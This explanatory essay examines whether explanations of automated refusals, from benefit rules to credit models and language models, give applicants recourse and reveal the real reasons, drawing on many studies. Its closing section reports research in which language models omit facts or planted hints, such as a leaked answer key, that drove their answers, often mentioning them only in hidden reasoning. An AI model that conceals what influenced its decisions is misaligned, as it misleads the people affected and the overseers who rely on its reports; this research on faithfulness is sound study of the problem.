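*Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a preprint by Arunkumar V, gives an invented example from American public housing. Federal rules bar families who have net assets above $100,000 or own a home they could live in. The housing authority refuses a family that is barred on both grounds. A small language model, Gemma-4-12B, receives the rules and the application and writes the explanation for the refusal, which cites the asset limit and the correct regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but the housing authority refuses it again because of the home.

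The family could have tested the first reason against its bank statements and found it correct. The reason was also faithful, since the asset rule did apply. (The rules made this decision and the model only wrote it up, so the model was not misreporting its own reasoning.) The model added that the assets barred admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". That is true, but a family could easily take it to mean that the assets were the only obstacle.

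### One fix for every reason

A reason is independent if its facts are enough for a refusal whatever else is on the application, but would not be enough if any one of them were left out. An explanation offers recourse only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal.

In symbols, let R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ be the independent reasons, each of them a set of facts, and let C be the set of facts that the explanation cites. C leaves out facts that define the request itself, because a student who applies for a different kind of aid after a refused Pell grant still doesn't have the grant. The explanation offers recourse exactly when

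C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

If the explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons, say R₂, the applicant can change everything it cites and R₂ will still be enough to refuse her. If it cites at least one fact from every reason, the uncited facts don't contain a complete reason for refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

A family may be refused for three reasons, each sufficient on its own and based on a different fact: its income is too high (R₁), its assets are too high (R₂) and it owns a home (R₃). If the letter cites only the assets, the family could reduce them and still be refused because of R₁ and R₃. A letter that cites the assets and the home still omits R₁. Only a letter that cites all three includes everything the family would have to change to get a different decision.

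Now take two reasons that share a fact. Suppose a lender refuses people who have debts above 40% of income and less than two years in their job. It also refuses people who have a missed payment and less than two years in their job. An applicant has all three problems, so her reasons are:

- R₁ = {debts, time in job}
- R₂ = {missed payment, time in job}

If the lender tells her only R₁, but in full, she has recourse because both reasons include her time in the job. Once she reaches two years, neither rule applies. If she pays down her debts instead, the second rule still excludes her. The condition guarantees that some change to the cited facts will work, but she may pick the wrong one. If the letter mentions only her debts, it cites no fact in R₂ and so gives her no recourse.

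### Checking that the reason is true

Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs that can decide any application. Three cover American food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, for example by determining who may edit a shared document. Each program is small enough to run on every possible combination of facts, which yields the exact list of independent reasons for any refusal.

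In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the refusals with several independent reasons had no single reason that offered recourse. The exception was a policy modelled on the software site GitHub, whose reasons share a fact about the user's role. Under the food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 possible refusals had two or more independent reasons. These figures count every combination of facts once, however rare it is among real applicants, so they don't measure how many real refusals have several reasons.

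Twenty language models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. Half of the refusals had one reason and half had several. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal.

The obvious way to check an explanation is to ask whether it names a rule that really applied. A good check should score an explanation that offers recourse above one that doesn't, and chance alone would do this half the time. When there was a single reason for refusal, this check scored the explanation with recourse higher 93% of the time for the small models. When there were several reasons, the figure was 49% across all twenty models. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% offered no recourse.

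Three language models also graded a sample of the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these grades were little better than chance at identifying which explanations offered recourse. The models did much better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. GPT-6 Luna then picked the better explanation 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, although Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. A deployer that uses a model to review its letters should therefore ask whether the named changes would make the request succeed, and should first test the model on cases where the deployer knows the answer.

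### Four or more reasons

The more independent reasons a refusal had, the less often the explanations offered recourse:

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning turned on or up | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

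The last row covers only 34 refusals, in which the applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average. A notice that follows Regulation B's guidance and stops at four reasons could therefore leave someone unable to change the outcome, even if all four are true. More computing effort helped some models with these cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

Adding one sentence to the prompt that asks the model to name every rule behind the refusal improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. But the small models' explanations became longer, and most of these models also cited more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. An applicant might then waste effort on something that hadn't counted against her.

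A deployer that runs the rules can avoid much of this by computing the reasons and giving them to the model. Three small models that received the full list offered recourse 95% of the time on average. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) supports this approach for a different kind of software, which solves optimisation problems. Models that received the reasons in a graph showing how they connect wrote more complete explanations. They mentioned on average 84% of the reasons in one application and 85% in another, compared with 64% and 69% when they received only the conflicting constraints.

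Even a good model has to guess when it can't read the policy. Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in 97% of refusals that had several reasons when it could read the policy, and in 58% when it saw only the application and the decision. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

### Following the advice exactly

An explanation can cite the right facts and still give bad advice. Arunkumar prompted three small models to specify exactly what applicants should change, then reran the rules with those changes. More than 80% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but the change led to approval only 17–21% of the time. When 13 models wrote to the applicant with no set length, following their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Some explanations may have failed because they named a problem but no remedy. Nobody has checked by hand how accurately the software read the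 proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than the others.

Sometimes nothing an applicant does could reverse a refusal. She can't change her age, and the study also treats citizenship as something she can't reasonably change. With such facts held fixed, between 45% and 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons could not be reversed, depending on the program. An applicant in this position needs to know that, but the study did not measure whether the models told her.

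The study has limits. It is a preprint by one author, uses synthetic applications, and simplifies the rules. Its food-assistance rules, for example, cover only people who live alone. No one acted on the explanations, whereas real applicants might call the office and ask what else is wrong. The standard prompt also asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, a poor substitute for a letter to an applicant. Nine of the 11 small models offered recourse more often when they wrote to the applicant without a length limit.

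Newer models and better prompts will change the percentages, but the rule about independent reasons is a matter of logic. If a letter mentions only the family's assets, the family has no recourse, whether a model or a housing officer wrote the letter.

### Correct decisions with missing grounds

In the housing case, a program made the decision and a model explained it. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six open language models do both, applying written rules to cases about policies, contracts, government regulations and basketball transactions and giving their reasoning. The researchers counted a justification as complete if it used the right rules, judged every required condition correctly, had evidence for those judgments, combined them properly and reached the right decision.

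In one of their examples, a model rejects a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The rejection is still right because the policy doesn't cover the claim, so the claimant could prove that she had the waiver and still get nothing.

On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications. Two older models based on DeepSeek-R1 pull this figure up, and the average for the other four is about 29%. The 40.2% figure may also be somewhat too high because the automatic labels missed some complete justifications. When people reviewed 360 responses, the labels had recognised only 78.5% of the complete ones.

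Other models were poor at detecting what was missing from a justification. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators on the correct decisions, and the best scored 57.69%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.44%. A model they trained on examples of complete and incomplete justifications scored 69.24%. Checking whether a proposed change would work may be easier, since a model only has to apply the rules to an altered case.

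Even a complete explanation offers no recourse if one of the reasons is something the applicant can't change. Yet Arunkumar found that 23% of the explanations that did offer recourse were incomplete. If two reasons share a fact, a letter can leave one out and the applicant may still find a change that works.

### When fixing one thing breaks another

Most lenders use scores instead of separate rules, but their applicants can run into the same problem. Barocas and colleagues note that when lenders tell an applicant which facts mattered, they assume, among other things, that she can change those facts and hold everything else constant. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to increase her income, and she moves to a better-paid job. Her time in her job falls to zero, and the lender may refuse her again for that. If she waits for a raise instead, her income and her time in the job both increase,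 so she needs a smaller raise than the lender suggested.

The housing family could have the same trouble even with a complete explanation. If it sells the home, the proceeds might push its assets back above the limit.

Lenders also have to compare unlike things when they choose which changes to mention. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's to $10,000, so the two could truthfully give the same person different advice. A lender can also choose what outcome its advice leads to. If it tells an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, she may never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could pick the rate that earns it the most.

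A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is following its advice to pay off her debts, and the new model may require something else. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the change it recommended. This would protect the applicant if the model changed, but it would also make lenders more cautious about giving exact figures.

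Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often a credit model leaves people with a single change that works. They trained models on public lending data and tried every change that each refused person could make. With the simplest model and data on 5,842 people, the refused applicants divided as follows:

- 41.0% could get approval by changing one fact;
- 36.8% had to change two or more facts together;
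- 22.2% could not get approval whatever they changed.

The share who could not get approval rose to 53.1% with a more complex model. The researchers then wrote notices with up to four reasons, using SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating which facts contributed most to a model's result. For the simplest model, 77.3% of the SHAP notices and 92.7% of the LIME notices included no fact that the person could change on its own to get approval. Much of this comes from the model, since most of these people had no such fact. But even when such a fact existed, the methods often listed others instead.

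Some of the changes that did work were strange. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another had a monthly income of $4,100 and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic for a real credit model to learn to reward a lower income. These were research models, and a lender might well have caught the problem. But an applicant given only "monthly income" as the reason would not guess that hers was too high.

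Cheon and colleagues would list only facts that an applicant can change to get approval. When no such change would get someone approved, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developer or a regulator. This would spare people useless effort, but it would take away their chance to contest the refusal. If a lender's model counts someone's age against her, she can't change her age, but she may be able to challenge the lender for using it. As Barocas and colleagues point out, she can learn what counted against her from the principal reasons, and what she could do about it from a counterfactual. An applicant may need both, and a lender could put them under separate headings in one letter.

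### Does naming every reason help people cheat?

There is good evidence that people change their behaviour or answers once they know how a decision works. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in which an app tracked how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Participants could earn money if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. When they learned how the app made its predictions, standard models became 23% less accurate on average. A model designed to rely less on behaviour that is easy to fake became only about 8% less accurate.

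The same researchers cite Camacho and Conover's study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who could get social benefits. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This is probably the strongest evidence for keeping such formulas secret.

Results from Indonesia are more reassuring. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census of 25 million households that it used to target aid. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, found that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions six months later. The difference then faded. Television sales did not change, so some people had apparently hidden a television from the interviewer rather than avoided buying one.

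None of these studies tested what happens when a refused person learns all the reasons in her own case. She would learn much less than the people in Kenya and Colombia, who saw how the decision worked for everyone. Some facts are hard to fake; for example, a housing authority can look up who owns a house. Dishonest applicants can already read the housing rules, which are public, so a complete letter mainly helps honest applicants who haven't read them.

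Arunkumar distinguishes benefit decisions from access control. If a computer system refuses an intruder and lists every missing permission, the intruder learns exactly which barriers remain. But a family that learns only one of three reasons loses months of benefits while it finds out about the other two. Arunkumar therefore recommends that explanations of benefit decisions name every reason.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because the closest one isn't always the most useful. Barocas and colleagues see a risk that someone could reconstruct a lender's private model if applicants saw many alternative explanations or had a tool to try out changes. But a few counterfactuals in one letter reveal little, and a lender can limit how often people use such a tool.

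Arunkumar says that an organisation that won't list every reason for refusing a benefit should at least say that more than one applies. Even that would have warned the family in the housing case to ask about the other reasons before it gave up part of its savings.

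## Why can one explanation not show what a system's actual reason was?

The rules for American public housing are published, so a refused family can look up what its letter left out, but someone refused a private loan usually has only the letter.

Suppose that a lender refuses a woman aged 58 with an annual income of 30,000 and tells her that her income was below its minimum of 32,000. (The figures are invented.) She can check her income against her payslips, and she will find that the letter is right about it. But the lender might have no minimum income at all and simply turn away everyone over 55. It would still have refused her, and it could have sent her the same letter. Here is what would happen to her and three other applicants under four possible rules:

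| Applicant | Refuse if income is under 32,000 | Refuse if age is over 55 | Refuse only if both are true | Refuse if either is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman: 58, income 30,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 60, income 25,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 58, income 40,000 | Approved | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| 35, income 30,000 | Refused | Approved | Approved | Refused |

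She can't tell from her own case which rule the lender used. The letter is faithful if the lender looks only at income, false if it looks only at age, and incomplete if it looks at both.

A second case helps only if the rules give different results for it. She learns nothing from a 60-year-old neighbour who earns 25,000 and was also refused. But if the lender refused a 58-year-old colleague who earns 40,000, low income can't be its only reason for refusing people. The letter might describe a second case by adding that the lender would have approved her at an income of 32,000, but only the lender can test it.

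### The bouncer problem

A person who sees only one set of facts, one decision and one explanation can't tell whether the explanation gives the actual reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved this formally in *The Bouncer Problem*. They imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. That is illegal, so he gives each person some other reason that they are likely to accept. If he blames a guest's white shoes, she can see that her shoes are white and that she was turned away, but not whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

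A reason of this kind implies that whenever a certain fact holds, a certain decision follows. The guest can confirm the fact and the decision in her own case, but she can't confirm that the fact always leads to the decision.

Le Merrer and Trédan also counted the rules that remain possible. Suppose a lender may lawfully consider three yes-or-no facts. These facts distinguish 8 kinds of applicant, and a rule can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Every rule has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and only one of the two refuses the woman. So 128 lawful rules fit her case, whatever rule the lender actually used. Most of them are absurd, but the table shows that more than one sensible rule can fit the same case.

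Their proof depends on several assumptions:

- The person can submit her facts and receive a decision and an explanation, but she can't inspect the software or the data behind it.
- She knows about only one decision.
- The software can use facts that the deployer wants to hide, as well as at least one that it is willing to mention.
- Nothing forces the deployer to base the explanation on the rule it used.

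They also assume that every explanation is true of the person's facts and consistent with the decision. This makes the result stronger, because a deployer that can get away with vague or incomplete reasons can hide something even more easily.

The proof no longer applies once people can compare cases. If the software uses a hidden fact, there must be at least two possible applicants who match on every other fact and get different decisions. But a second case picked at random will rarely reveal such a difference. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on German credit records and replaced applicants' ages with those of other people in the data. The decision changed an average of only 1.40% of the time, which is why auditors design pairs of test cases deliberately.

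### Honest explanations leave the same gap

Suppose the lender really does require a minimum income and says so. The woman gets the same letter she would get from a lender hiding an age limit, so the lender's honesty alone doesn't help her tell the two apart.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone lies. They start with all the rules the software might be using and keep those that would give this person the same decision. Then they keep only the rules that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this final set is less complex than the set that matched the decision alone. A set's complexity is roughly the variety of patterns its rules can fit.

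By this measure, several popular methods fail on complex models. A counterfactual is uninformative if the person knows only that the result changes smoothly as her facts change, but becomes informative if she also knows a limit on how fast it can change. A deployer could therefore help by disclosing such a limit, or by giving an explanation that covers a range of people. "We refuse everyone with an income below 32,000, whatever their age" is far more informative than a sentence about one applicant, and a single approved applicant with an income of 31,000 would disprove it.

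Günther and colleagues go further and call today's explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for something of this kind. That overstates what they proved. If a lender truthfully tells the woman that she would qualify at 32,000, she can work longer hours and get the loan, even though she knows very little about how the lender decides other applications.

Unlike the applicant, an honest lender can run its model on as many cases as it likes, so it can find out in seconds whether a 35-year-old with her income would have been approved. But if the model combines hundreds of facts, the lender can't point to a single line where income decided the outcome, and it still has to choose which facts to call the reasons.

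### How LIME and SHAP assign weight

Many deployers leave that choice to a post hoc method such as LIME or SHAP, which works out an explanation after the decision.

LIME makes thousands of copies of the applicant's record with some facts altered and runs them through the model. It then finds a simple formula, a weighted sum of the facts, that approximates the model's results. Copies that resemble her real record count for more. LIME treats each fact's weight in the formula as its importance.

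SHAP compares her with another person, such as an approved applicant, or with a whole group. It starts from the other person's record, switches the facts to hers one at a time, and measures how much the score changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on which facts have already been switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order. These averages add up to the difference between the two scores.

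*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the choice of explanation method can matter. An applicant's late payments add 3 to her risk score, and her recent applications for credit add 2.5. Her short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4, but only in combination. SHAP averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors can be introduced. The short history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before the heavy use and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its average is 2.

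| Factor | Weight according to SHAP | Fall in her risk score if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

If the lender's letter has room for two reasons, SHAP selects the late payments and the recent applications. But the applicant would gain most by fixing one of the other two factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

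LIME could produce either ranking here. Suppose each altered fact takes its value from the approved applicant's record. If LIME relies almost entirely on copies with one alteration, it gives the short history and the heavy use a weight of 4 each. If it counts every combination of alterations equally, it gives them 2 each, as SHAP does.

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides up the gap between two scores, while the last column measures the effect of one change. Shanklin and colleagues point out that testing single changes can mislead too. If either of two facts is enough for a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Regulation B requires a lender to state the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons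 with a version of SHAP, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had read an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal, and another in which it counted against the refusal.

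Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. On records of criminal defendants and loan applicants, the methods disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining a simpler model. On images, however, LIME and SHAP largely agreed. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

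Later work has found the same problem. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagree on how much a fact mattered, or even on whether it counted for or against the person. It recommends treating agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That might make a model easier to explain, but two methods can also agree because they make the same simplification.

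Even a single method can produce different reasons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP's results depend on how the data represent a fact. For instance, a lender might record someone's age as a number or as a range. The choice of comparison group also matters, as it did for traditional scorecards. In a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. Her record and the model stayed the same, but the main reason for her low score changed with the comparison group. It was her missed payments when she was compared with a broad group of people who had just passed, and her use of credit when she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers.

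Testing which explanation is more faithful does not settle such disagreements, because the tests also give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues describe one test that keeps only the facts the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the lender, which refuses anyone who is over 55 or has an income under 32,000, tells the 58-year-old woman only about her income. This explanation passes the first test, because her income alone is enough for a refusal, but fails the second, because the lender would still refuse her for her age.

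A single explanation can sometimes expose a fault in the model. For example, LIME might indicate that a higher income counted against an applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if higher incomes ought to help, such a result shows that the model is inaccurate for somebody, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong about that applicant.

### When the deployer can pick the explanation

Disagreement between explanation methods is a nuisance for an engineer who wants to fix a model, but it is more serious when a lender has to explain a refusal that it would prefer nobody to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in such cases. A complex model usually has no unique true reason for a decision, so many explanations are defensible. The lender can choose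 the one that suits it, and a court or regulator will struggle to prove that it should have chosen another.

A deployer can choose among many explanations for the same decision. In one study, four methods of explaining one model's prediction about one person gave four different accounts of which facts mattered. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, the study found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A deployer can also choose a method's settings, the comparison group and the model itself.

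Even if a decision has no unique true reason, some explanations of it can still be false. If a model never uses postcodes, a lender that blames a postcode has said something false, and anyone who can run the model can show it. Bordt and colleagues accept that some explanation methods are unreasonable and that an examiner can rule them out. But the lender can still choose among explanations that each contain some truth. It can name the late payments, which the applicant can't dispute, and omit a figure for her use of credit that might be wrong.

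A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a credit notice already settles which comparison group to use. The notice should show where an application fell short, so the lender should compare it with applications near the approval threshold, not with very strong ones. They find nothing in that purpose that settles how to handle joint effects.

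The lender would still choose which model to use. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) note in *Equally Good, Yet Different* that of two equally accurate models, one may base a loan refusal mainly on income and the other mainly on credit history. They studied AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically build many models and recommend the best. For each of 28 data sets, they checked whether the models that performed almost as well as the best one relied on the same facts. H2O's models differed more in the facts they relied on, which gives its users more opportunity to pick a model for the explanation it produces.

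Choosing a model for the kind of explanation it gives differs from choosing a convenient explanation method after a refusal. If the lender really uses the model it chose, an explanation based on income can be faithful to that model. But models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so some people may be refused a loan because the lender preferred one kind of explanation.

Published work also shows that explanations can be made to look innocent while the decision is not.

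Refused applicants might try to protect themselves by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations they would need. It considers methods such as LIME, whose explanations are meant to hold only for people similar to the applicant. To check an explanation, the group needs several other people to whom it should also apply. Suppose it applies only to the tenth of applicants closest to the original applicant on each of ten unrelated facts. That is one applicant in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so the group almost certainly won't find another person it covers.

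Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations for complex models and that someone needs more access to the model. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP. Even an explanation that passed the check could mislead, as the explanations of the biased bail model misled the law students.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can run the system would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for someone looking for discrimination across thousands of cases. But the woman aged 58 can't run the system, and if the lender has her income wrong, the letter may be her only clue to the mistake.

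### Would a model that people can read solve this?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using post hoc explanations for important decisions and instead use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. Günther and colleagues quote her description of post hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong".

Such models remove much of the difficulty for anyone who can see them, and they leave the lender far fewer explanations to choose from. If the lender's whole rule is "refuse if income is under 32,000", nobody needs LIME or SHAP to find out whether age matters. For a model that only adds up weighted facts, both methods recover the weights, as Günther and colleagues note.

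Each of the four rules in the table at the start of this section takes a few seconds to read, but the woman still can't tell which one the lender used. A simple model helps her only if the lender shows it to her or to someone acting for her. Le Merrer and Trédan's result holds for any kind of model that the person can't see, so they could illustrate it with decision trees, which most researchers regard as easy to explain. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the deployer and the person have opposing interests.

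She also needs to know that the model she is shown is the one used to refuse her. The lender could publish the income rule and apply the age rule, or it could have changed its rule since she applied. Publishing a rule makes a false account riskier, because anyone who learns of an approved applicant with an income of 31,000 can contradict it. But a refused applicant aged 58 with an income of 30,000 can't contradict it from her own case, because she would be refused under either rule.

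Le Merrer and Trédan suggest borrowing a solution from cryptography. A company that runs a calculation for a customer can sometimes return a proof with the result, which lets the customer verify that the company ran the calculation as agreed. In 2019, Le Merrer and Trédan knew of nobody who had adapted such proofs to explanations. Without such a proof, an auditor would have to rerun the decision with the recorded facts and the version of the model that the lender used at the time.

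## Do language models report the reasons behind their own decisions and refusals?

LIME and SHAP estimate from outside which facts moved a model's result. A lender that assesses applications with a language model can more easily ask the model why it refused someone, and get a fluent answer within seconds. These answers, which researchers call self-explanations, contain information about how the model decides. But they often leave out a fact that changed the decision, and a reader can't tell from the text when they have.

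A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, each time running a large calculation on all the text so far to pick a likely continuation. Suppose a lender's model reads an application and writes "Refuse". When a loan officer asks why, the model runs the same kind of calculation on a longer text, which now includes the refusal and the question, and writes a plausible answer. Nothing in this procedure requires that answer to describe the calculation that led to "Refuse".

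Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because it comes first, it can affect the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning may leave out some of what influenced that answer.

### Change one fact and ask again

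Since nobody can read the actual reason off a language model, researchers compare what it writes with how it behaves. The main test has four steps:

1. Give the model a case and record its decision and its explanation.
2. Change one fact in the case and leave the rest alone.
3. Give the model the altered case in a new conversation, several times over because its answers vary, and see whether the decision changes.
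4. Check whether the explanations named that fact.

If the decision changes but the explanations never mention the fact, they have left out part of the actual reason.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The candidates were a highly intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages but never their gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If skills and age had determined the choice, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, still without mentioning gender. One explanation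 credited her with more life and work experience, although the model had usually rejected the 54-year-old man with the same profile.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two people is incompetent, and added a weak piece of evidence about each person. They found that models cited this evidence to justify choices that came from the stereotype.

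Matton and colleagues turned the test into a score and applied it to 30 of these questions and 30 from medical licensing exams. For each fact in a question x, they estimated how much the model's answers changed when the fact changed:

effect = average of D( P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x) ) over the altered questions x′.

Here P(Y | x) is how often the model gives each possible answer Y, estimated from 50 runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. The score is the correlation, across the facts in a question, between each fact's measured effect and how often the explanations implied that it mattered. It is 1 if the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effect.

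| Model | Questions about stereotypes | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's 0.56, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than any other fact about her, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects, so a doctor using them to check the advice would have looked at the wrong facts.

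### Hints that go unmentioned

Some researchers plant a hint instead of altering a fact. They might add a note to a multiple-choice question that a professor favours answer B, which is wrong. If the model then switches to B, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its response mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models often failed to mention hints they had used, with disclosure rates as low as 25%.

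Young gave 12 open models, DeepSeek-R1 among them, 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
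| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A deployer that sends people only the model's final answer would therefore leave out the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, even though its own copy of the reasoning usually mentioned it. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint.

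Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they usually said so in both the reasoning and the answer. When the hint was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer key, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that this comes from training rather than an intention to deceive. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave anything that looks bad out of that answer.

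These percentages are rough. A search for words such as "source" or "pattern" will find passages unrelated to the hint and miss paraphrases. Young also counted every case where the model chose the hinted wrong answer, so some may be mistakes it would have made anyway. In other work, Young found that the choice of detection method alone can change such results by up to 30 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper prints the strict instructions given to a model that judges whether reasoning does so. The reasoning must make clear that the hint caused the choice, for example by stating that the professor suggested B "which is why" the model chose it. Any explanation of a large calculation has to leave something out, so an omission doesn't make the rest false.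 That is a fair defence of omitting a minor influence, but not of omitting one that changed the decision, because a refused person would want to dispute it.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models rarely acknowledged this when asked. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, most models almost never disclosed its influence, while Qwen3-235B did so 17.9% of the time.

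Most such tests put the hint in the user's message. A lender's model is more likely to use a software tool to fetch a credit file or a string of emails, then draw its own conclusions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two situations in 15 open models. They gave each model clues to a person's outlook, such as whether she was liberal or conservative, then asked about something on which that outlook might matter, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Among the answers that followed the person's outlook, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

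All 15 models recorded this less often when the clues came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw material, such as browsing history, than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the tool gap by at most 7 points. The exact rates depend on which model does the judging, but a second judge reproduced the main findings. None of the tests involved loans, but a model that infers something about an applicant from documents it has fetched is working under the conditions in which the reasoning was least complete.

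### One sentence about religion

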